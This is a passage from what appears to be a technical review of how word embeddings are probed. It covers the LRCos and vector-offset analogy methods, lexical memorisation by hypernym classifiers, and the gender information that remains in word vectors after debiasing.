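The other method, LRCos, combines logistic regression with the cosine. To find the capital of France, it works as follows:

1. Take the known capitals as positive examples. Take their countries, plus as many random words as there are capitals, as negative examples.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier on these vectors.
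3. Give every word x in the vocabulary the score P(x is a capital) × cos(x, France).
4. Answer with the highest-scoring word.

On BATS, Drozd and colleagues held out two of the 50 pairs at a time and trained on the other 48. They trained their own vectors on about five billion words of English. They tested skip-gram and GloVe vectors with 300 numbers each, and vectors with 1,000 numbers made by compressing a matrix of co-occurrence counts with singular value decomposition (SVD). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for skip-gram and GloVe.

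| Relation type | Skip-gram: offset | Skip-gram: averaged offset | Skip-gram: LRCos | GloVe: offset | GloVe: averaged offset | GloVe: LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| Derivation | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Lexical | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Encyclopaedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 | 40.6 |

LRCos improves most strikingly on derivation with skip-gram vectors, where it answers four times as many questions as the offset. Because LRCos uses 48 example pairs and the offset uses one, the averaged offset is a fairer comparison. Averaging accounts for about half of LRCos's improvement over the offset on encyclopaedic relations and a third on inflection. It accounts for only 4 of the 34 points on derivation, so the extra examples alone do not explain the classifier's success there.

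LRCos sometimes does worse than the offset methods. With GloVe vectors, the averaged offset beats it by 4 points on encyclopaedic relations. On the Google set, averaged over categories, GloVe scores 67.8% with the plain offset, 74.2% with the averaged offset and 70.9% with LRCos. Counting all questions equally gives more weight to the large capitals categories, and LRCos then scores 73.7%, below even the plain offset at 79.6%. With skip-gram, LRCos and the averaged offset are nearly tied on the Google set, at 78.0% and 78.3%.

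The SVD vectors gained the most from LRCos on the Google set, going from 49.4% with the offset and 54.0% with the averaged offset to 72.6%. Of the three kinds of vectors, SVD ranks far behind the others with the offset method but slightly ahead of GloVe with LRCos. Adding dimensions to the vectors did little for the offset method and sometimes hurt it, whereas LRCos kept improving. Drozd and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's ability to ignore irrelevant dimensions.

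### Whether the vectors encode the relation

Drozd and colleagues conclude that the information the offset misses is "actually encoded in the embedding". Sommerauer and Fokkens later made the same inference about danger. The inference is sound about the offset, because a low offset score doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information needed to find the answer, but it is less clear what that information consists of.

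LRCos never learns which capital belongs to which country. Its classifier is trained on a list of capitals and a list of other words, so shuffling the pairs would not change what it learns. LRCos connects Paris to France only through the cosine similarity of their vectors. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) states the assumption that a pair is likely to be correct if its words have a high cosine and the second word is of the right type. LRCos therefore needs the vectors to show that Paris is a capital and that it is closer to France than other capitals are, but not to represent the relation "is the capital of". Classifiers trained on pairs of words to recognise category relations can similarly ignore the link between the words.

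The averaged offset ignores the pairing too, since the difference between two centroids does not depend on who goes with whom. For word vectors of length 1, it ranks words by

x · (b + μ\_t − μ\_s) = x · b + x · (μ\_t − μ\_s)

The first term is closeness to the source word, and the second is the score of a difference-of-means classifier for the target class. The averaged offset and LRCos thus combine the same two kinds of score. LRCos fits its classifier's weights and multiplies the scores, while the averaged offset uses fixed weights and adds them. The 30-point gap on derivation could come from the better classifier or from a better balance between class and closeness. Multiplying the averaged offset by two or three would give the class more influence, but Drozd and colleagues do not report trying this.

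LRCos's mistakes are what one would expect from a method that combines class membership with vector similarity. Drozd and colleagues checked the wrong answers for four relations, using SVD vectors. On verbs with "re-", 28% of LRCos's answers had the right feature but belonged to the wrong word, compared with 14% for the offset method. On third-person forms, the figures were 18% and 7%. Given "happen", LRCos answered "realizes" instead of "happens". For Johnny Depp's occupation, it scored "screenwriter" at 0.36 and "actor" at 0.35.

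LRCos also depends on closeness about as much as the offset does. In Rogers and colleagues' tests with GloVe, it got 85.6% right when the cosine between source and answer was between 0.7 and 0.8, and 7.4% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Unlike the offset, LRCos scores about 44% whether or not the query words are allowed as answers, because the classifier can reject "France" as a capital even though the word is close to itself. Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, compared 60 sets of word vectors and found that those with high LRCos scores also tended to do well on ordinary tests of word similarity.

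A classifier that could recognise the offsets themselves, for example by separating France-to-Paris from France-to-Tokyo, would be more direct evidence that the vectors represent the relation separately. Drozd and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried to build a classifier from the offsets of all the pairs, without success. They give no details, so their failure is only weak evidence against a separate representation.

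Repeated words may have inflated some of the encyclopaedic results. Many countries share a language and many famous people share an occupation, so when one pair is held out for testing, its answer can still appear among the positive training examples. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019), which builds on LRCos, warns that splitting the data by pairs is not enough and removes every word of the test pair from training. On the name-to-occupation relation, LRCos scored 52% and the offset method 11%, and part of that lead probably comes from training examples that labelled "philosopher" or "president" as a correct kind of answer. Derivation largely avoids this problem because almost every source word has its own derived form.

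How much this matters depends on the relation. "Madness" is the "-ness" word closest to "mad", and there is little more to the relation than that. Skip-gram vectors evidently encode enough to find such words. Class and closeness are not enough to find synonyms and opposites. The opposites of adjectives are also adjectives, and "warm" may be as close to "hot" as "cold" is. LRCos scores only 15% to 18% on lexical relations, but this does not show whether the vectors contain those relations in some other form.

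### When offsets should work

Theoretical work has since explained why offsets succeed for some relations. It starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Word2vec and GloVe vectors are roughly a compressed table of PMI values. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute independently affects which words the word occurs with. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor for each attribute, so its logarithm is a sum. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so subtracting their PMI values with any third word cancels every term except gender. That term doesn't depend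 on royalty, so it is the same for "man" and "woman", and the two offsets are equal.

In this model, the result holds despite random noise and the removal of the word pairs that make up the analogy. Korchinski and colleagues also built vectors from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Vectors based on the logarithm of the ratios solved more Google analogies than those based on the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

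*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derives a condition for exact offsets without assuming attributes. The quantity PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) must be the same for every pair in the relation, with a matching equality across pairs. Real text often breaks this condition. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports that most country-currency analogies fail with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. In Ethayarajh's test with GloVe, the averaged offset found 96% of common capitals but 27% of currencies, even though the tested pairs had contributed to the average.

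Ethayarajh also replaced the offset with a matrix that rotates or stretches the source vector. Offsets scored 78% on average, rotations 76% and general linear maps 80%. Ethayarajh fitted the matrices to imitate the averaged offset, so the similar scores are unsurprising. Still, the results show that a good offset score is compatible with more than one description of how the vectors encode a relation.

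### Analogy tests on newer models

Vectors from large language models do not necessarily do better on these tests. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, ran BATS on 13 models. Each answer was chosen from about 80,000 dictionary words, excluding the query words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. OpenAI built Ada-002 and Google built PaLM2 Gecko to produce vectors, while the Llama models generate text.

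| Model | Offset | Averaged offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 32.3 | 38.6 | 46.1 |
| GloVe | 34.8 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| Ada-002 | 41.2 | 44.7 | 37.5 |
| PaLM2 Gecko | 39.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama 2 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The low Llama scores are weak evidence about the knowledge in those models, because Mahajan and colleagues gave each model single words and used the representations from the last layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that both choices make properties of words harder to read. For Llama 3, vector arithmetic found 7.9% of inflected forms, fewer than the 10.0% found by taking the nearest neighbour of b alone.

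The classifier's loss on Ada-002 is harder to explain. On derivation, LRCos scored 48.2% and the averaged offset 73.4%, the reverse of the skip-gram result. One possible cause is that Ada-002 gives even unrelated words a high cosine. If nearly all cosines fall in a narrow range, multiplying by them hardly changes the ranking, so the source word has little effect on which answer LRCos picks. Mahajan and colleagues found these high cosines in Ada-002, the Llama models and OpenELM, and LRCos scores lower than the averaged offset in all of them. LRCos scores higher in PaLM2 Gecko, which does not have these high cosines. Subtracting the average vector before taking cosines would test this explanation.

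Vector offsets can solve analogies almost perfectly when the data suit them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained models on short sequences of digits and tested analogies such as 217 − 310 + 350 ≈ 257, in which each position changes separately. The correct sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time, although the candidates were only the sequences used in the test. Natural language is less regular, and *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that models generally do worse on sets made up only of analogies about meaning than on sets that include grammatical ones.

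Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, replaced the offset with a matrix for each BATS relation. They joined the two vectors of each pair end to end and looked for a matrix that maps every related pair, and no unrelated pair, to zero. They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and tested GloVe and two contextual models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error was zero for inflection and derivation in all three models, but averaged 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopaedic relations and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexical ones. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that linear maps approximate many grammatical relations in GPT-J, a larger model.

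The zero errors are weaker evidence than they appear, however. A GloVe pair has 600 numbers, and each derivational relation has between 101 and 202 related pairs. With so many numbers and so few pairs, a suitable matrix exists for almost any vectors, including random ones. The higher errors may also have little to do with the models. Suppose the related pairs include Canada–English, Canada–French and India–English. Then, whatever the vectors are,

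(India, French) = (India, English) + (Canada, French) − (Canada, English)

Any matrix that turns the three related pairs into zero will also turn the unrelated pair India–French into zero. Every model will therefore have some error on relations in which words recur, which may be why the three models score so alike. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured the error on the same pairs they used to fit the matrix. Testing on held-out pairs, as Drozd and colleagues did for LRCos, would better show whether the matrix had captured the relation.

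## Category relations, where classifiers ignored one word of the pair

LRCos found capitals without learning which capital belongs to which country, because its classifier received one word at a time. A classifier that receives both words of a pair could in principle learn the link between them. By 2014 several groups had reported success with such classifiers on category relations, in which the second word, called the hypernym, names a category that includes the first, as "animal" does for "cat". Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, compared these methods and concluded that they learn which words tend to be hypernyms instead of learning the relation, and so accept "animal" after almost any first word.

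### Five datasets and nine kinds of vectors

Each test item is an ordered pair (x, y), labeled for whether x implies y. The five datasets take their pairs from different sources.

| Dataset | Positive / negative pairs | How its makers got the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 880 / 2,060 | People judged nouns that already occurred in similar contexts |
| BLESS 2011 | 1,337 / 13,210 | Negatives are parts (cat, tail), members of the same category (cat, dog) and random nouns |
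| Baroni 2012 | 1,385 / 1,385 | Positives from WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations; negatives by shuffling the second words |
| Turney 2014 | 920 / 772 | Pairs from 79 relations, which linguists marked as implying or not |
| Levy 2014 | 945 / 11,657 | Nouns from medical statements that differ in one noun and imply each other or not |

Only BLESS and Baroni are purely about categories. In Turney, 77% of the positive pairs have some other relation, as in coat and warmth or chair and legs.

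Levy and colleagues built nine kinds of word vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, one for each combination of three definitions of context and three ways of building a vector. A word's contexts were the five words on either side, the two words on either side with their positions marked, or the words linked to it by syntax. The vectors came from a full table of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero, from the same table compressed by SVD to 500 numbers per word, or from skip-gram, also with 500 numbers per word.

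They also represented each word pair in four ways: x and y joined end to end (concatenation), the difference y − x, x alone, and y alone. They trained logistic regression and support vector machines on each of the four and reported the best result for each dataset.

### Results with and without shared words

The first test split each dataset at random, so the same word could appear in both training and test pairs. Levy and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the identity of the second word, encoded as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position assigned to that word. This input contains no information about meaning, so the classifier can succeed only by lexical memorisation. For example, if most training pairs ending in "animal" are positive, it labels every test pair ending in "animal" positive.

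For the second test, they divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and dropped every pair that mixed the two, which removed about half the data. They compared the classifiers with plain cosine similarity, accepting a pair if cos(x, y) was above a threshold tuned on held-out pairs. The table gives F1 scores. The last column is calculated from the share of positive pairs in each full dataset, so it is only approximate for the test pairs.

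| Dataset | Shared words: identity of y | Shared words: identity of y plus vectors | No shared words: best classifier | No shared words: y alone | No shared words: cosine | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
| Baroni | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
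| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

Memorisation explains the BLESS result completely, because adding the word vectors to the second word's identity did not improve the score. BLESS is easy to memorise because its second words repeat so often: Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, counted only 129 different ones in 1,185 of its category pairs. Memorisation is also a good explanation for much of the score on Levy 2014. It explains less on Kotlerman, Baroni and Turney, where a classifier given only the second word's identity scores below one that always answers yes. The 0.802 on Baroni must therefore come mostly from the vectors.

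Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, had already seen signs of memorisation on BLESS. They trained classifiers to sort word pairs into four relations. A support vector machine on concatenated vectors got 98% right when test words could also appear in training, and 76% when they could not. Logistic regression on vector differences dropped only from 90% to 84%.

When the training and test sets share no words, cosine beats every classifier on Kotlerman and Baroni. The Kotlerman result means little, because answering yes to every pair would also score 0.461. The nouns in that dataset were all chosen for their similarity, so cosine can barely tell the pairs apart, and a tuned threshold probably accepted nearly all of them. Cosine's win on Baroni is narrow but real, because that dataset's negatives were made by shuffling, and shuffled pairs such as "leader" and "rider" are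 often less similar than a word and its hypernym.

Cosine fails on BLESS, where many of the negatives are closely related words. Roller and colleagues compared each word's nearest neighbours in the four relations. In all three sets of vectors they tried, cosine was highest for members of the same category, followed by hypernyms, parts and random words. A threshold that accepts cat–animal will therefore usually accept cat–dog. A 2016 competition showed a similar split between detecting that two words are related and identifying the relation. In *CogALex-V Shared Task*, Shwartz and Dagan (2016) reached an F1 of 0.747 on the first task with cosine alone. On the second, a classifier on the word vectors scored 0.411, and their best system, which also used text connecting the two words, scored 0.445.

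Dropping the first word lowers the classifiers' scores by less than five points on four of the five datasets. On Baroni, scores fall by eleven points to 0.663, about what a classifier would get by always answering yes. This is expected because the same second words appear in Baroni's positive and negative pairs.

### Banana and animal

A classifier could rely mostly on the second word and still reject an obvious mismatch. To test this, Levy and colleagues recombined the first and second words of the true pairs in the test set into new pairs, such as banana and animal, leaving out any that were already on the list of true pairs. A classifier's match error is the share of these recombined pairs that it accepts. A classifier that recognises the relation should have high recall and low match error, while one that ignores the fit between the words should have about the same recall and match error.

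Across all the datasets and configurations, the fitted line was

match error = 0.935 × recall

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs therefore typically accepted about 75% of the recombined ones. Some recombined pairs may happen to be true, but far too few to explain a slope so close to 1.

The weights of one classifier show what it had learned instead. Levy and colleagues trained logistic regression on the uncompressed vectors, in which each number corresponds to a known context word and its position. The contexts with the largest weights for y included "any", "every" or "other" just before the word and "such" or "including" just after it, as in "any animal" and "animals such as cats". Other heavily weighted contexts were specific to a dataset. In the medical dataset, "psychosomatic" just before a word counted as evidence because many of the nouns there imply "symptom".

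### Why the fit between the words drops out

A linear classifier on concatenated vectors has weights u for the first word and v for the second:

score(x, y) = u · x + v · y + b

On differences, the score is w · y − w · x + b, which has the same form. In both cases it is a sum of one number for x and one for y. For any two pairs it follows that

score(cat, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

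If both true pairs score above the threshold, at least one of the false pairs must too, regardless of the weights or the amount of training data.

Levy and colleagues derive the problem from the way a support vector machine computes its score. It compares the test pair with certain training pairs (x_s, y_s), using a similarity formula called a kernel, and adds up the results with positive weights for positive training pairs and negative weights for negative ones. For vectors of length 1, the linear kernel is

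concatenation: K = x · x_s + y · y_s

difference: K = x · x_s + y · y_s − x · y_s − y · x_s

Every term in both formulas compares a test word with a training word, so neither includes x · y, the cosine of the two test words.

The effect appears in an invented example where the three numbers in a vector stand for animals, food and being a category word. "Cat" and "dog" are (1, 0, 0), "banana" and "carrot" are (0, 1, 0), "animal" and "mammal" are (0.6, 0, 0.8), and "vegetable" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The positive training pairs are dog–mammal and carrot–vegetable, with equal weight. With concatenation, cat–animal gets 1 + 1 from the first training pair and 0 + 0.64 from the second, for a total of 2.64. Banana–animal gets 0 + 1 from the first and 1 + 0.64 from the second, which is also 2.64.

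| Test pair | Kernel total, concatenation | Kernel total, difference | Cosine of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, animal | 2.64 | 1.44 | 0.6 |
| banana, animal | 2.64 | 1.44 | 0 |
| cat, banana | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

Both kernels reject "banana" as a category, but neither rules out "animal" as a category for "banana". Cosine similarity separates the first two pairs.

A sum of separate scores for the two words can still compare them in one respect, such as how general they are. If w measures generality, w · y − w · x is positive whenever y is more general than x. This should hold for all the true pairs in Baroni and at least about half of the shuffled ones, which would give an F1 of up to about 0.8. A linear classifier on differences may have reached 0.769 there in this way. If so, it learned something about both words, but not whether they are related.

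Levy and colleagues also extend the argument to polynomial kernels, where it is too strong, because a quadratic classifier can represent the dot product x · y. Squaring the concatenation kernel produces the term 2(x · x_s)(y · y_s), which in effect gives the classifier every product of a number in x with a number in y, and x · y is a sum of such products. With 500 numbers per word, however, the classifier would have to learn from only a few thousand training pairs which 500 of the 250,000 products make up the dot product.

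### Putting the similarity back

The repair that Levy and colleagues tried was a kernel with the missing term built in:

K = [(x · y)(x_s · y_s)]^(α/2) × [(x · x_s)(y · y_s)]^((1−α)/2)

The first bracket measures how similar the words within each pair are, and the second measures how similar the two pairs are to each other. α balances the two. In the invented example with α = 0.5, cat–animal scores 0.77 and banana–animal scores 0. They also tried a Gaussian kernel on the difference vectors. It depends on the length of y − x, whose square is 2 − 2(x · y) when the word vectors have length 1.

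With these kernels the slope of match error against recall fell from 0.935 to 0.618. Classifiers that accepted 80% of true pairs would then accept about 49% of the mismatched ones, which is better but still a lot. The F1 scores, again without shared words, changed less:

| Dataset | Better of the two linear kernels | Gaussian kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.332 |
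| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Baroni | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.641 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.229 | 0.252 | 0.244 |

Levy and colleagues call the improvement incremental and attribute part of it to the kernels' being non-linear. On Baroni, though, the improvement is nine points, and the new kernel also beats plain cosine by seven. Baroni's negatives are mismatched pairs, which a linear kernel cannot reject. Nearly all the pairs in Kotlerman are similar, as are many of the false pairs in BLESS, so knowing that two words are similar adds little on those datasets. Roller and colleagues had unknowingly made a similar fix. They also gave their classifier on differences the square of each difference, and those squares add up to 2 − 2cos(x, y). Leaving the squares out lowered its accuracy on BLESS from 84% to 80%.

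Levy and colleagues suspect that vectors of single words may lack information about how two words are related. The phrase "animals such as cats" connects the two words, but the vectors record separately that "animals" occurs before "such" and that "cats" occurs two words after it. The poor results of their repair support this only weakly, because the repair relied on overall similarity, which is one of many ways to compare two vectors.

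### Asymmetric measures that need no training

Cosine also can't distinguish cat–animal from animal–cat at any threshold, because it gives both pairs the same score, although only the first is a category relation. Researchers have therefore designed asymmetric similarity measures, most of them based on the idea that a general word occurs in most of the contexts of a specific one, and in others too. For example, people write about both cat fur and animal fur, but they write about animal rights far more than cat rights.

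These measures work on context counts or PMI values, which are never negative once the negative PMI values are set to zero. Writing x_c for the value of context c in x's vector, three of them are

WeedsPrec(x → y) = (sum of x_c over the contexts that x and y share) / (sum of all x_c)

ClarkeDE(x → y) = (sum of min(x_c, y_c)) / (sum of all x_c)

invCL(x → y) = √(ClarkeDE(x → y) × (1 − ClarkeDE(y → x)))

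Suppose "cat" occurs 4 times with "fur", 3 with "milk" and 3 with "purr", while "animal" occurs 5 times with "fur", 2 with "milk", 6 with "rights" and 7 with "wild". WeedsPrec is 7/10 from cat to animal and 7/20 from animal to cat. ClarkeDE is 6/10 and 6/20. InvCL, which also requires the general word to have contexts that the specific word lacks, is 0.65 and 0.35. The cosine is 0.42 in both directions.

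Another measure, SLQS, ignores overlap and compares how informative the two words' contexts are. It takes the contexts most typical of each word, computes how evenly each context spreads over the vocabulary (its entropy), and uses the median E:

SLQS(x → y) = 1 − E_x / E_y

The score is positive if y keeps vaguer company than x.

In practice the inclusion measures are unreliable. In two of the three sets of vectors that Roller and colleagues tried, all the measures ranked members of the same category above hypernyms. Roller and colleagues also trained a classifier on differences, kept the 500 contexts it ranked as most relevant, and computed the measures using only those. On a score where 1 means that all of a word's hypernyms come first, invCL rose from 0.18 to 0.58. Cosine stayed at 0.20, and choosing 500 contexts at random made almost no difference. So the vectors did contain evidence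 of the category relation, but irrelevant contexts had obscured it. The useful contexts were mostly words about animals, plants and artefacts, the subjects of BLESS, so the selection probably wouldn't work for other topics.

### Accuracy against robustness

Shwartz and colleagues compared many such measures, including cosine, with logistic regression on ready-made word vectors. They used BLESS and three other datasets and scored each method by average precision over its 100 highest-ranked pairs. At each true pair in the ranking, they calculated the share of pairs up to and including that one that were true, then averaged these shares.

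The classifiers were clearly more accurate, scoring 0.87 to 1.00 at separating hypernyms from one other relation at a time. The best untrained measure in each comparison scored 0.77 to 0.94, and no measure was best in all of them. These scores make the untrained measures look better than they are, because they cover only the top of the ranking. When hypernyms had to be separated from all the other relations in BLESS together, the best measure scored 0.54 on the first 100 pairs but 0.051 on the whole list. Hypernyms make up 5% of that list, so a random order would have scored about the same.

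Shwartz and colleagues also disagree with part of the earlier diagnosis. When they repeated their experiment with no words shared between the training and test sets, the classifiers' scores did not fall dramatically. They had discarded around 30% of the pairs instead of half, and kept about 90% of the rest for training. They suggest that the larger drops in 2015 came partly from small training sets. They also point out that a classifier can learn that a whole region of the vector space contains hypernyms, rather than memorising particular words. It can then recognise "appliance" in the test because "device" was in the training data.

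That makes the classifiers less dependent on exact words but no better at judging pairs, as a further test showed. Shwartz and colleagues added 139 mismatched pairs, such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon, to their BLESS test pairs. The best classifier's average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575, and it accepted 121 of the 139. The best untrained measure, the geometric mean of cosine and WeedsPrec, rose from 0.818 to 0.882. Extra false pairs cannot move a true pair up a ranking, so the rise presumably comes from the cut-off at 100, but the measure evidently did not mistake the mismatched pairs for true ones.

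This test favors similarity measures, since a rifle and an animal have little in common. Pairs like cat–dog would be much harder for them. Combining the two approaches did not solve the problem either. Shwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of many measures, and it did well on the dataset it was trained on, but its performance dropped sharply on a different one.

Classifiers trained on newer static vectors also tend to rely on one word of the pair. In *Assessing the impact of Word Embeddings for Relation Classification*, Antonov and Buscaldi (2023) trained logistic regression on concatenated vectors for WordNet pairs. Eight of the ten heaviest weights for the category relation were on the second word. Their best WordNet model reached a precision of only 0.13 on terms from AI research, where about one pair in ten was a category pair.

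### Lexical memorisation in language models

BERT and its successors can process both words together, so the score need not be a sum of separate parts, but they can still memorise. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2023), in *Fine-tuning language models to recognize semantic relations*, trained BERT and Google's T5 further on labelled word pairs, which changes the models' own weights. The models had to name the relation between the words, such as category, part or, in some datasets, opposite. Removing words shared between the training and test sets cut the training data to about a third, so they also trained on ordinary splits of the same reduced size. The difference between the two scores is the effect of shared words. The human scores come from three people who each judged 100 pairs per dataset.

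| Dataset | BERT: shared words | BERT: no shared words | T5: shared words | T5: no shared words | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K&H+N | 0.933 | 0.733 | 0.963 | 0.719 | 0.98 |
| BLESS | 0.889 | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| ROOT09 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.853 | 0.95 |
| EVALution | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.82 |

The effect is large on K&H+N and close to zero on EVALution, so memorisation depends at least as much on the dataset as on the model.

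Removing shared words does not remove every shortcut. Roussinov and colleagues gave 100 invented names, such as "car air" and "circle air", to a model trained on a dataset without shared words. It classified all of them as airlines. It also accepted all 30 real airlines they tried as airports, and 62% of them as record labels. Most positive pairs in that dataset contain a proper name, and most negative pairs are unrelated in topic, so a model can score high by accepting any name on the right topic.

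Probes are similarly sensitive to recurring words. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a small neural network on BERT's vectors for pairs of words. According to Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, its accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was new, but below 0.60, close to guessing, when both words were new.

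Cao and colleagues themselves tested newer models with a probe that does compare the two words:

score(x, y) = xᵀ W y

W is a table of learned weights, one for each product of a number in x with a number in y. Cao and colleagues kept training and test words apart and took the two words of each pair from different sentences. For hypernyms, the probe's F1 was higher than with random vectors by 0.19 to 0.25 in three contextual models and by 0.12 with static vectors. They give no scores for an ordinary split, so their results don't show how much memorisation would add in these models. The low scores are weak evidence that the information is missing, because the main results use only the last layer and the training data is small for the size of the probe. For the two largest models, W has nearly 17 million weights per relation and fewer than 3,600 distinct pairs of hypernym meanings to learn from.

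Probes may do better when the model reads both words in one prompt. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), reversing the two words lowered a probe's accuracy on hypernyms by only 0.07 to 0.09 in three models, including Llama 3.1.

Asking the model directly requires no trained classifier. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2-2B questions such as whether a poodle is a mammal, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Before any further training, this comparison ranked true category pairs above false ones with an AUC of 0.97, even though the false pairs included similar concepts. The model may still favour "yes" for common category words, but it had no labelled training list from which to memorise them.

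## Gender information left in word vectors after it was declared removed

The experiments so far tried to read information from unmodified vectors. Researchers concerned about gender bias have instead changed the vectors to remove gender information. This is a hard test of how they measure that information, because if their measure drops to zero and other methods still find the information, the measure was incomplete.

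In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the Google News word2vec vectors that Sommerauer and Fokkens later used. Arithmetic on those vectors produced the analogy in the title.

### The gender direction and its removal

In its simplest form, the measure is the projection of a word's vector on the difference between "he" and "she", with all vectors scaled to length 1:

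bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The occupations closest to the "she" end were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to the "he" end were maestro, skipper and protege. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

As with analogies, a single pair is noisy, so Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, and computed the direction g that accounts for most of the variation among their differences. They measured the bias of a set of vectors by averaging |cos(w, g)| over the vectors w of words that should be neutral. The average was 0.08 for 327 occupations.

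Their treatment has two steps. The first subtracts the gender component from every neutral word and restores the length to 1:

w ← (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The second adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. "Babysit" is then equally close to both, so by this measure the bias is zero by construction. Crowd workers judged 6% of the 150 best she–he analogies stereotyped, down from 19%, and scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

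*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) introduced a different method, GN-GloVe, which changes how GloVe learns its vectors. Training pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. It also pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector towards a right angle with the gender direction. The method reduced the bias by 35% compared with ordinary GloVe.

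### Clusters, neighbours and a classifier

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested both sets of treated vectors. It left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and labelled the others as male or female by their projection on he − she in the untreated vectors. In word2vec, the most female words included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male words included "rookie" and "burly".

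They first took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and sorted them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance without using labels. They then checked how well the groups matched the old labels. Next, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had formerly been male-biased and correlated this count with the word's own former bias, both for words in general and for a list of professions. Finally, they trained a support vector machine with curved boundaries on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would score 50%.

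| Test | Word2vec: before | Word2vec: after treatment | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the old labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

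"Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Male and female first names also kept their different associations with career and family words in both sets of treated vectors.

The treatment of word2vec had some effect. Among professions, former bias accounted for 56% of the variation in the neighbour counts before treatment and 37% after. The classifier's error rate rose from under 2% to 11%. K-means recovers less gender information from GN-GloVe than from the treated word2vec vectors, while the classifier recovers more. K-means tends to split words along their largest differences, so a lower score may only mean that gender is no longer among the largest.

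These tests used the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female, about a fifth of the word2vec vocabulary Gonen and Goldberg used. A classifier would probably do worse on words that had leaned only slightly one way. The classifier may also recognise topics. The male list includes "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female list includes "bra" and "sew", so a classifier could score well by telling sport from clothing. This doesn't affect Gonen and Goldberg's main worry, since a program that sorts job applications could discriminate by topic just as well. Testing whether the vectors record gender apart from topic would require comparing words within one topic, such as softball and football.

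Bolukbasi and colleagues had used that pair as an example of what they called indirect bias. In the untreated vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". After treatment it dropped from the top of the softball list, which they took as a promising sign. But their formula for indirect bias counts only the part of a similarity that comes from the gender direction g, so the treatment sets this measure to zero as well.

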